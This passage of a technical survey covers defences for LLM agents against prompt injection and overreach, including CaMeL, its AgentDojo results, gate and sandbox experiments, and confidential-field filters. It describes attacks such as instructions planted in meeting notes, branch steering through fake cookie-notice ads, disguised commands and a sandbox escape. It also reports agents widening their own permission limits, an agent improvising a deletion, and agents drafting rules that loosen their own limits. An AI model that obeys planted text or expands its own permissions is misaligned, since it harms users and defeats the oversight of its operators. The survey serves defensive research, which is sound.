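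Conditions like these limit what an attacker can gain from the 400 refunds. If the gate sends refunds only to the original payment method, and never for more than the customer paid, an attacker has to buy something before stealing anything. The shop then loses goods to dishonest customers who keep them after a refund, a problem shops already know how to deal with.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

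Information is harder to add up than money. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose individual actions are all permitted but whose combined effect breaks a policy. In one experiment, an agent running the openly downloadable model Qwen3-30B shared calendar information under a limit on total disclosure, and exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented all the violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the risk depended on the model as well as the rules.

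They also prove that some leaks escape any guard of this kind. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers a colleague slot 10 on a day with an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 on a day with the same free slots and a confidential interview. Both offers are permitted, yet a colleague who learned the pattern could detect the interviews.

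The policy requires any two runs with the same authorized information to disclose the same thing. A single run is always consistent with itself, so no single run can break the policy. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag any run, and it misses every leak of this type, however well it reasons. When Pandey and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the runs one action at a time, eight approved every step. When given both runs together, eight of the nine caught the leak in all 30 trials.

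Changing what the assistant reads is simpler than accepting false alarms or comparing runs. If it receives only a list of free and busy slots, it can't leak the reasons someone is busy. Pandey and colleagues suggest this approach but note that the assistant loses whatever help those reasons would have given. For example, a person might sensibly leave a gap after a difficult interview, but this assistant wouldn't know the slot was an interview.

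### Free-text arguments

A finite list of action types can still allow a huge number of actions. Suppose the application fills in the order number and the model chooses only the refund amount. Between one penny and £50 there are 5,000 possible refunds, few enough for a person to examine them all. SendEmail is also a single action type, but a 1,000-character body can take more than 10^1,431 forms even if it uses only lowercase letters and spaces. The email might contain a polite apology, a link to a fake login page or a promise of the £5,000 refund that the gate would block.

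Some object that the calculus is too restrictive. Bhattarai and Vu reply that it can be extended to cover any legitimate use, as long as it excludes "unbounded, free-form execution". But their sample list includes SendEmail with a free-text body. The labels limit which information may go into that body, but not what the model makes up. An action type called RunCommand would be worse, because it would give the agent a shell.

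A builder can properly bound an email only by bounding its text. For example, the agent could choose among thirty approved replies and fill in an order number. This works for routine questions but badly for customers with unusual problems, who often need a reply most. Restricting the recipients is weaker but leaves the agent more useful, since a terrible email to a colleague usually does less damage than one to a stranger.

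Free text is also a risk inside the agent. Trinity's worker may receive a summary written by the planner, and an attacker who controls the planner can put instructions in it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list pass from the part that reads untrusted text to the part that acts. In their shopping agent, one model reads each product review and returns two scores, including a number from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product, and the model that makes the purchase never sees the review's text. They built three agents this way, and prompt injection no longer succeeded against any of them.

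A fake review can still earn a 10 and sell a bad toaster. Jacob and colleagues leave misleading content like this out of their threat model. But the attacker can now only change a score, where before the review could have told the agent to do something else entirely. (CaMeL, the next design, takes another route and fixes the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text.)

### Harm without a definition

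Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously the objection that designing a good gate may be intractable. They concede that judging whether an arbitrary action is safe is related to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. They answer that Trinity only enforces policies that people have specified, and that those policies may have to be conservative.

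But people cannot always specify what they want. "Harmful" has no exact definition, unlike the halting problem. A £50 refund to an honest customer and one to a skilled liar may be identical in every field the gate can read. Whether a blunt email is harmful depends on who reads it and who is judging.

Cryptographers and security researchers who have tried to formalize agent security write this judgment as a test, φ(request, context, result), which is true when a result is both helpful and harmless. They use φ to work out what follows if separate components can approximate its parts. They do not expect anyone to program φ itself, because they think no algorithm can define what makes an answer correct or useful.

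Their construction has two components. A "creative" AI writes code to carry out the user's request, and a "boring" AI accepts or rejects the code according to a set of rules. If the creative AI meets its goal with probability *p*₂ and the boring one judges correctly with probability *p*₁, the combination succeeds with probability

*p* ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

If the two components succeed 99% and 98% of the time, for example, the combination succeeds at least 97% of the time, because the failure rates add up in the worst case. A similar result holds under attack if each component is secure by itself. This is a useful way to divide the problem, but the guarantee is only probabilistic, unlike the £50 cap, and someone still has to establish the two success rates.

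For stronger guarantees, the creative AI must write its code with enough structure and explanation for the boring AI to prove that the code will obey the rules when run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* objects that if a guardrail must be as intelligent as the model it oversees, its owner might as well use the guardrail instead of the untrusted model. Requiring proofs partly answers this objection, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker can be far simpler than the model that writes the proofs.

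An attacker may persuade the creative AI to stop cooperating and write obscure code. A checker that requires a proof will reject that code, so the user loses some work but nothing dangerous runs. If the checker is instead a language model that only judges the code, the attacker could get dangerous code through by fooling that model too.

In the shop, the creative AI might write a program that refunds everyone who bought a faulty kettle, along with a proof that no refund exceeds £50, no order appears twice and the total stays under £1,000. A checker could confirm these limits without any information about kettles, but it could not confirm that the kettles were faulty.

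## CaMeL: fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

A gate decides whether an action is permitted, but an attacker may still influence which permitted action the agent proposes. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, removes most of that influence. A language model writes a program from the user's request alone, and ordinary software runs it. The emails, files and web pages that the program opens can supply values but cannot add steps.

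Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It has three parts:

- The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the program in a restricted version of Python.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
- The interpreter, which contains no language model, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It records where each value came from and checks a policy before every call.

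In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defense he had seen that did not just add more AI. He was not a neutral judge, since CaMeL builds on his own 2023 "Dual LLM" proposal, which already separated the two models.

Unlike Trinity's planner, CaMeL's planning model never reads untrusted material. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem suggests that some input might still make it write a malicious program, but the attacker does not choose the model's input, so a builder can learn something useful from how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use. In effect, CaMeL makes the worst-case assumption about the quarantined model but relies on the planning model being unlikely to go wrong.

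### One request from start to finish

In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document he wants are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the planning model might write:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title    = extract(notes, "Which document did Bob request?", Text)
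address  = extract(notes, "What is Bob's email address?", EmailAddress)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planning model writes all five lines before the agent opens the notes. It refers to the notes' contents only through names such as "title" and never sees what those names stand for.

The interpreter runs the first line and tags the notes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag, one for the sources of a value and one for the people who may read it. The second and third lines each send the notes to the quarantined model with a question and a required type of answer. The third line accepts only an email address, so the quarantined model cannot return a paragraph of instructions there. Both answers inherit the notes' tags.

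The fourth line fetches the document. Before running the fifth, the interpreter calls the policy for sending email, a Python function that examines the arguments and their tags. The policy might allow attachments to be sent only to people who already have permission to read them. If Bob is one of them, the interpreter sends the email. If the address is unfamiliar, the system can ask the user to approve it.

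### What a planted instruction can change

Suppose an attacker adds text to the notes telling AI systems to delete the shared drive and to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The text may fully mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot delete anything, and the program has no line that deletes files.

The false address is more dangerous because the program does send an email, so the attacker gets the document by changing a value, without adding a step. Debenedetti and colleagues found this flaw in Willison's original proposal. In CaMeL, the policy should block the email because the attacker is not allowed to read the document.

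The attacker could also change the title so that the program fetches a salary review. The policy blocks the email if Bob isn't allowed to read salary reviews. If he is, the policy allows the email and he gets the wrong document.

A fixed plan can also prevent harm when nobody is attacking. A program written in advance would probably not have included the deletion that the PocketOS agent improvised mid-task. But if the planning model misunderstands the request, it can write a harmful program that only the policies can stop.

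### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark whose first author is also Debenedetti. It has 97 tasks in a simulated office, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. It also has security tests, in which something the agent reads contains a planted instruction. The original version had 629 of these tests, and a later version has 949.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so in *Indirect Prompt Injections* they compare its published results for GPT-4o with their own run of the undefended model. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 83.0% of the tasks when not under attack, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, it completed 53.6% of the tasks and no attack succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

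*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. Only one would have cost the user money. In that case, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, which the attacker had altered. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the matching words as a success.

Later reruns found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design, which lets the model keep choosing actions as it works, completed 59 but let some attacks through.

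*The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models, and the results help explain the loss. With policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs on each model, about half as many as with the checks off. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that no sensible program for the task would contain, so fixing the plan was normally enough. In the other 47, the attack could succeed within a legitimate program, and stopping it reliably required the policy checks.

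CaMeL's main guarantee doesn't depend on recognizing attacks, because no wording in a tool result can add a line to a finished program. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simpler defense that does have to recognize them, in which a second language model removes suspicious text from each tool result before the agent reads it. With this filter, GPT-4o completed 74.1% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark and no attack succeeded, which is a better result than CaMeL's. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak to be a good test, and that weakness matters less for CaMeL's guarantee than for the filter.

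Newer models also resist more of the benchmark's attacks on their own. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without any defense, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attacks tailored to their targets had defeated every leading model in a large competition.

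### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose making agents less general and describe six ways to do it. One is code-then-execute, and CaMeL is their example of it.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What usefulness it gives up |
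|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model never sees the results of its actions | It handles only requests that fit a prepared list of actions |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results cannot change the list of actions | The agent cannot choose a step because of an earlier result |
| Map-reduce | A document cannot affect how the agent processes other documents | Tasks have to split into independent pieces |
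| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | That model cannot adapt to what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | Nothing runs outside a program written in advance | The agent cannot handle a situation the program did not foresee |
| Context-minimization | The user's prompt is gone when the model writes its answer | The answer may miss details from the original request |

How much an agent loses by fixing its plan in advance depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the loss to be small for an email and calendar assistant, because outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes. A database assistant loses more, because although it can still write a query and plot the results, it can no longer look at the results, decide they don't answer the question and try another query.

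A fixed list of actions can also allow too much. If a file assistant commits to searching for files and moving them, a planted instruction may still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Map-reduce works better here. A separate model examines each file and returns only a yes or no, so a malicious file can affect only what happens to that file.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

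Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. An agent asked to fix a failing test cannot choose which file to change until it has read the error message. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from having to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result made an extra step necessary. In other cases, a tool had no data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

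The planning model can write branches for expected results, but it can also give untrusted text too much control. One AgentDojo task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the *LLMbda* reruns, the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. Although the program was fixed in advance, the file's contents determined every action. With policy checks off, two attacks succeeded this way.

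Other designs do without a fixed plan. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, in which a single model reads results and writes more code as it goes. A type checker examines the code before it runs and rejects any that would send private data somewhere it isn't allowed to go. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, and its only recorded failure again involved a quoted hotel review. But *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that without a fixed plan, TACIT's security depends entirely on the type checker.

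The agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* can explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted when a task requires it. This roughly doubled the share of banking tasks completed compared with CaMeL under full policy checks, and attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A user who makes such a request gives anyone who can edit the file some authority over the account. An agent that refused to act on files would prevent this theft but would also be unable to pay genuine bills from them.

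### Agents that operate a screen

Fixing a plan in advance is hardest for agents that use a computer through its screen, because they normally look at a new screenshot before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write the whole program without seeing the screen. At each step, the program uses a quarantined model to check the screen for situations the planner anticipated, such as a visible cookie notice, and takes the branch written for that case.

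Programs for screen tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. About half of a typical screen program never runs, because it covers situations that do not arise.

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defense, the protected version completed 31, or 28%, on the first attempt. The researchers' headline figure is 57%, the share of tasks completed in at least one of five attempts. This measure is generous, because somebody has to recognize the successful attempt, and on a live account the failed ones may already have changed something. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a similar design that consulted the planning model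 again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

The program's branches allow a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many of the programs contain a routine that closes cookie notices. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the quarantined model then returns the position of the advertisement's button. The agent clicks the button and arrives at the attacker's site without departing from its plan.

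Policies are little help here, because a rule can refer to a clear action like "send email", but "click at this position" might mean anything. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, which exposed simple banner advertisements but missed a more elaborate kind. They also used a second model to check the first, and defeated that check with small changes to an advertisement's pixels. The attacker still cannot make the agent take an action that isn't in the program, so a program that never transfers money is safer to run than one that does.

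### Teams of agents

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of agents, each protected separately by CaMeL. A coordinator asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

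The first agent and the coordinator followed their programs correctly. But the coordinator's program copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as coming from its user and wrote a program that also sent the email. This weakness accounted for every attack that still succeeded when each agent had its own CaMeL. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

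Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by giving each request between agents two parts. Instructions go to the receiving agent's planning model, and data goes into variables that this model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and no attack succeeded once this design was in place.

On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The extra rule for requests between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Fixed plans seem to reduce completion rates less when the model is better at planning, though five models are too few to establish how far this trend will go.

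### Who writes the policies

Foerster's and Peters-Gill's groups both ran CaMeL without policies, so their figures measure only the effects of fixing the plan. A company would also need policies for each tool. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain these policies, which is one reason CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this. He has worked on application security for two decades and admits that he still has not fully figured out Amazon's system for cloud permissions.

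Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect large organizations with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicate and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping the rules in one place, written in a purpose-built language, so that many tools can use the same rule, such as "share only within the company".

Because the whole program is written before any of it runs, software can also check it in advance. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues built a checker for rules that are awkward to express as CaMeL's checks on individual tool calls. For example, a security team may require that its agent close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. If some path through the program breaks the rule, the checker returns that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the program before any tool runs. The checker has to simplify loops, so it may reject safe programs. It also leaves rules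 about actual values, such as a particular recipient, to CaMeL's checks during the run.

The policies also depend on correct tags, and *The LLMbda Calculus* found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets the variable "rich" to true and then changes it to false if the secret account balance is low. When the balance is high, the second step never runs, so "rich" never receives a secret tag. The program can then email an outsider only if "rich" is true, and the email reveals that the balance is high. An outside attacker does not normally write the program, so exploiting this would probably require a planning model that writes such code by mistake or a user who pastes in a malicious request. Tallam and Miller consider the malicious paste realistic, because CaMeL trusts whatever the user types.

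When a policy cannot settle a case, the system can ask the user, but people who get too many questions stop reading them. Tallam and Miller would let the agent read non-sensitive information without asking, and would require a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files if an untrusted value is involved, and stronger approval for irreversible or external actions. CaMeL's tags make this practical because they record where a recipient's address came from, so the system can ask about an address taken from a stranger's email but not about one the user typed.

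### False statements in the data

The tags record where a statement came from but not whether it is true, so false information can cause errors without a planted instruction or a policy violation. If the meeting notes wrongly say that Bob wants last year's budget, CaMeL will send him last year's budget. An assistant that summarizes a supplier's report will repeat a false sales figure in it.

A false or malicious statement can also do damage if the user believes or obeys it. In Tallam and Miller's example, a PDF contains a line, disguised as a system message, that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside address. CaMeL can prevent the agent from forwarding the file, but the agent's summary may repeat the line, and an employee may obey it. Tallam and Miller propose scanning each answer for suspicious instructions before the user sees it, though the scan would have to recognize the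 attack from its wording. The interface could also use the tags to show the employee that the line came from the supplier's PDF.

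## Two experiments comparing instructions, approval and enforced limits

A builder can write a limit into the agent's instructions, have a person approve risky actions, or enforce the limit in software. Written instructions failed at Replit and PocketOS, but two incidents cannot show how often instructions fail or what drawbacks the alternatives have. Two experiments from 2026 provide some figures, one for commands on a Windows computer and the other for confidential fields in trade documents.

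### Three models told to ask first

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested instructions alone on Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. All three received the same system prompt (standing instructions that precede a user's request), which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed actions five times. Some actions were routine, some were openly dangerous, and 59 were dangerous actions disguised to get past the rules. Going by the majority of each model's five answers, Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of the 59, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59.

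These figures understate how well the instructions worked. A model could answer that an action should run, that it should not, or that a person should approve it first. Jing counted a request for approval as letting the action run, because an agent working alone or under an attacker's control may end up granting its own request. But a model that asks for approval has followed its instructions, and a careful person could still refuse. The experiment did not test how well people decide which actions to approve.

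### Different answers to the same question

The five repetitions of a case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even though Jing set the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, a model always picks the most likely next token, so the same request should get the same answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial models give varying answers even at temperature zero. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with demand. A different batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly affects the total because computers round as they add. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), this difference can change which of two tokens the model picks, after which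 the rest of the answer diverges.

Other researchers have found much less variation in the final verdict. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models. At temperature zero, the verdict changed across five runs for 5% to 12% of the requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, as few as 12% of a model's answers repeated exactly, but the verdict changed in at most 4.3% of cases. Larsen found that verdicts changed most often on borderline requests, and many of Jing's cases may have been borderline, since the models had to decide whether an action needed approval. Jing's software also could not interpret 85 of the 2,249 answers, which may have lowered the agreement further.

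If a model serves as the gate, even modest variation in its answers matters because an agent can try again. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous action 80% of the time and its answers are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A gate with fixed rules would block all five.

### Adding a gate and a sandbox

Jing built such a gate and placed it between the agent and the operating system. The gate uses 17 rules and no language model. A planner proposes an action, and the gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. An executor runs what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases, including 117 disguised actions that could run.

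With no checks, 98.3% of the disguised actions got through. A simple gate that searched commands for dangerous text lowered this to 43.6%, the complete gate lowered it to 30.8%, and adding the operating system's sandbox lowered it to 7.7%. Each test assumed that an agent had already proposed the action, so the 98.3% does not measure how often agents attempt such actions.

The last step gives the clearest comparison because only the sandbox changed, and it stopped 27 of the 36 actions that the gate had let through. The gate has to recognize a dangerous command from its text, so a disguised command can get past it. The sandbox restricts where a program can write, whatever the command looks like.

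Jing also tested whether an agent could use an approval for something other than the approved action. In an early version, an agent could get a file approved, change its contents and then run it. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. The final version ties each approval to the file's exact contents and lets the agent use the approval only once. Having the executor check the contents again just before running the file raised the share of blocked attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%.

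Jing found all four of the program's defects by running it, not by reviewing the design. One defect made two kinds of request fail every time. The system treated these failures as refusals, so it looked stricter than it was.

### What ran on real software

The 7.7% comes from a behavioral model, a program that predicts what the sandbox would block. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the disguised actions against the real sandbox, on a relocated copy of the system. The outcome was clear enough to judge the sandbox in 66 cases, and five of those actions, or 7.6%, took effect. The two percentages almost match only by coincidence, because the model had predicted five successes among the 94 actions and none of them was among the five that occurred.

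Three of the five actions deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and Jing treats a fourth as unreliable because the agent had left its own temporary files. The fifth was a real escape from the sandbox, which blocked writes everywhere outside the workspace but blocked deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. The behavioral model included the false assumption that a sandbox that blocks writing to a location also blocks deleting there.

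A second test, on real software, gives better evidence for the sandbox. Jing ran the same actions with the sandbox on and off. In the 88 usable pairs, 45 actions got through only with the sandbox off, and none got through only with it on. The first attempt at this test went wrong when two actions, run with the sandbox off, reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

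The sandbox also blocked legitimate work. In the behavioral model, the full system denied 11 of 54 ordinary tasks, or 20.4%. Five of these only read files, which the real sandbox permits, so Jing corrected the figure to six tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The other six denials occurred because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of writable folders, so a builder could probably avoid most of them by making the lists match.

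With instructions alone, Claude Opus 5 failed to run only one of 30 ordinary tasks, and the other two models ran them all. This count understates the disruption to users because it, too, treats a request for approval as permission. On ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 5 asked for approval in 28.0% of its answers and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%. In real use, each request would have interrupted somebody.

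### Keeping confidential fields from the model

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tests limits on what an agent may read. The agent looks up certificates of origin, trade documents that record which country goods come from. An agreement with the data's owner lets the agent see details such as origin and quantity, but not who exported, produced or will receive the goods. Lee and Lee either stated this rule in the prompt or enforced it at the tool call, with software that removes the protected fields from the result before the model receives it.

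Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the rule was only in the prompt, and in none when a filter enforced it. Lee and Lee measured this by inspecting the data that would be sent to a model, without running one. A prompt cannot change what a tool returns, so the first result was certain in advance. The second shows that the filter worked on these documents, though they acknowledge that they designed it to succeed on cases like these.

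They then tested nine model configurations. With the rule in the prompt, protected values reached the model in all 439 trials that counted. When requests were designed to extract those values, 56 of 219 answers revealed a protected value. A small open model gave 47 of those 56 answers, and three configurations revealed nothing. With the filter, no model received or revealed a protected value, and the agents completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks, the same number as without the filter.

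A builder who only wants to keep names out of the answer might therefore decide that a prompt is enough for some models, but a model can leak a protected value even while refusing to provide it. In a separate test of prompts alone, 27 of the 52 leaks came from refusals that quoted the value.

The filter failed when the protected value was not in a named field. Lee and Lee prepared 16 such cases. In some, the value appeared in free text, in a scanned attachment or as a fragment. In others, a reader could work it out from permitted fields. They could score seven cases automatically, and the value reached the model in all seven. They do not know what share of real trade documents has this problem, but many contain written remarks and scans.

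Checking permissions at every step also added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call in Lee and Lee's tests, or one second over a fifty-step task. Storing each decision for five seconds removed nearly all the delay, but the system then permitted 99 more requests after the owner withdrew permission.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) reports a test in which enforcement had a larger downside. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, who work for Redpanda, a company that runs an enforcement system of this kind, gave agents simulated business software. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through. Enforcement lowered the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%, but it also lowered the share of requests fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the lost work had involved a violation, and enforcement raised the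 share of tasks completed safely by about 22 percentage points. Even so, four answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received and must have reconstructed from other information.

### Hiding a tool or forbidding its use

A builder can also leave forbidden tools out of the list that the model sees. Lee and Lee cite figures for this from *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), but mislabel one of them. They report that agents under "prompt-only control" chose forbidden tools 48.5% to 68.5% of the time. In Uppala's experiment, those agents had received no instructions about permissions. (The abstract of Uppala's paper contains the same mistake.) Agents that were given a list of permitted tools and told to use no others chose forbidden ones 4.0% to 37.0% of the time.

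| Model | No instruction | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Instructions therefore helped two of the models a great deal and the third only a little. The zeros follow from the design, because a model cannot choose a tool that is not on its list, and Uppala's software checks every call again in case the model guesses the name of an unlisted tool.

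Uppala wrote the 200 tasks so that the most suitable tool was forbidden, and required the models to call a tool, so they could not decline. When Uppala removed this requirement and made 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, with only the written rule in place. The 11.5% in the table probably overstates how often the model would break the rule in normal use.

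Even with the forbidden tools hidden, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool instead of stopping 71% of the time on the same 100 requests. It could not take the forbidden action, but it might have done something else that nobody wanted. On ordinary requests, hiding tools raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% under the written rule to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%.

### Agents that write their own rules

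An enforced limit offers little protection if the agent can change it. Jing keeps the policy file where the agent cannot write to it, but some companies may want agents to help write policies because writing them is slow. In Lee and Lee's design, an agent reads a company's old database and drafts the rules for sharing it. An agent that drafts policy can loosen the limits on itself or other agents, perhaps because an attacker has planted an instruction in the database. Lee and Lee call this the "authorship hazard". They would let agents draft rules but require a person to approve them before they take effect.

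The person reviewing a draft may not see what it changes. Suppose the policy bars agents from reading identities, and a separate list classifies the recipient's name as an identity. If an agent reclassifies the name as a public trade fact, other agents can read it, even though the policy's text is the same. The reviewer may think the agent is just correcting a label.

Lee and Lee tested this on 90 edits, having preregistered the edits' design and the analysis. For each edit, they compared the system's decisions on 344,512 possible requests before and after the change. Six edits only reclassified a field, leaving the policy text unchanged, and all six changed what agents were authorized to do. Reclassifying one identity field as public allowed 80 requests that the system had previously denied.

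A checker that compared only the old and new policy texts necessarily missed all six. A version that also examined classifications flagged them all for human review. Of the 84 edits to the policy text, 69 had an effect. The checker missed 33 of these under a narrow reading of its instructions. Under a broad reading it missed none, but it also flagged 15 edits that changed nothing. Lee and Lee designed the edits to loosen the rules, so these counts show that the problem is possible but don't show how common it is. They also did not test whether reviewers would reject the flagged edits.

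They did estimate how many reviewers a central office would need if it approved changes for many companies. Suppose each company submits λ drafts in a given period and each approver can review *C* of them. A share π of the drafts are a company's first rules for some data, which always need review, and the checker flags a share *e* of the others. One approver can then serve

*C* / (λ[π + (1 − π)*e*])

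companies. Lee and Lee set *C* at 20. With λ = 0.2, π = 0.05 and *e* = 0.71, one approver can serve 138 companies. If each company submits one draft per period and every draft is a first one, the number falls to 20. For 5,000 companies, the office would need between 37 and 250 approvers.

The value of *e* comes from an earlier set of test drafts, about three quarters of which were attacks, so it may be much too high for normal use. Lee and Lee calculate that if 99% of drafts were harmless and few of them changed a classification, *e* would be about 0.03. In the first example, one approver could then serve about 1,300 companies. But those calculations use the narrow checker, and a broader one would send more drafts to review.

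### Limits that agents widened themselves

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, observed an agent expanding its own permissions in software that lets it change its settings. A user had asked the agent to create a file in a folder where it could not write. The agent added the folder to its list of permitted locations and created the file.

The researchers then made 72 requests to a version of GPT-5.6, and in 25 cases it widened one of its limits. In 17 of these, the user had explicitly asked for the change. In the other eight, the user had only described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network, and the model widened a limit to achieve it.

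Written prohibitions worked only when they matched the wording of the request. A prompt that listed the protected settings by name stopped all the requests that used those names, but the model still widened a limit on 10 of the 36 requests that described a goal. A prompt that described the forbidden effects stopped all the requests that described a goal, but not all of those that named a setting. Hossain and Mahmud then had the settings tool reject changes to protected settings. In 167 cases across two models, the agent attempted 65 such changes, and the tool blocked them all. This check applies only to that tool, so an agent with a shell could still edit the settings file directly. It also blocks changes that the agent's owner requests, because the tool cannot tell the owner's request from a stranger's.

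Some newer designs let a model propose rules but restrict which ones take effect. In *Trident* (2026), an amendment made while the agent is working takes effect only after the user confirms its exact text, and cannot exceed a fixed root policy. *ActGov* (2026) has a model draft policies and a mathematical solver check them against predefined security conditions. Lee and Lee point out that administrators also confirm these policies, except in the fully automated version, where the model proposes the policies that govern it.

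Models also make mistakes when they write rules. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that drafted each policy in a single step made errors in 62.5% of the policies meant to deny an action. Some of these faulty policies passed the usual syntax checks but prohibited nothing. Additional checks with fixed rules caught all such errors in the test set.

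### What these benchmarks cannot show

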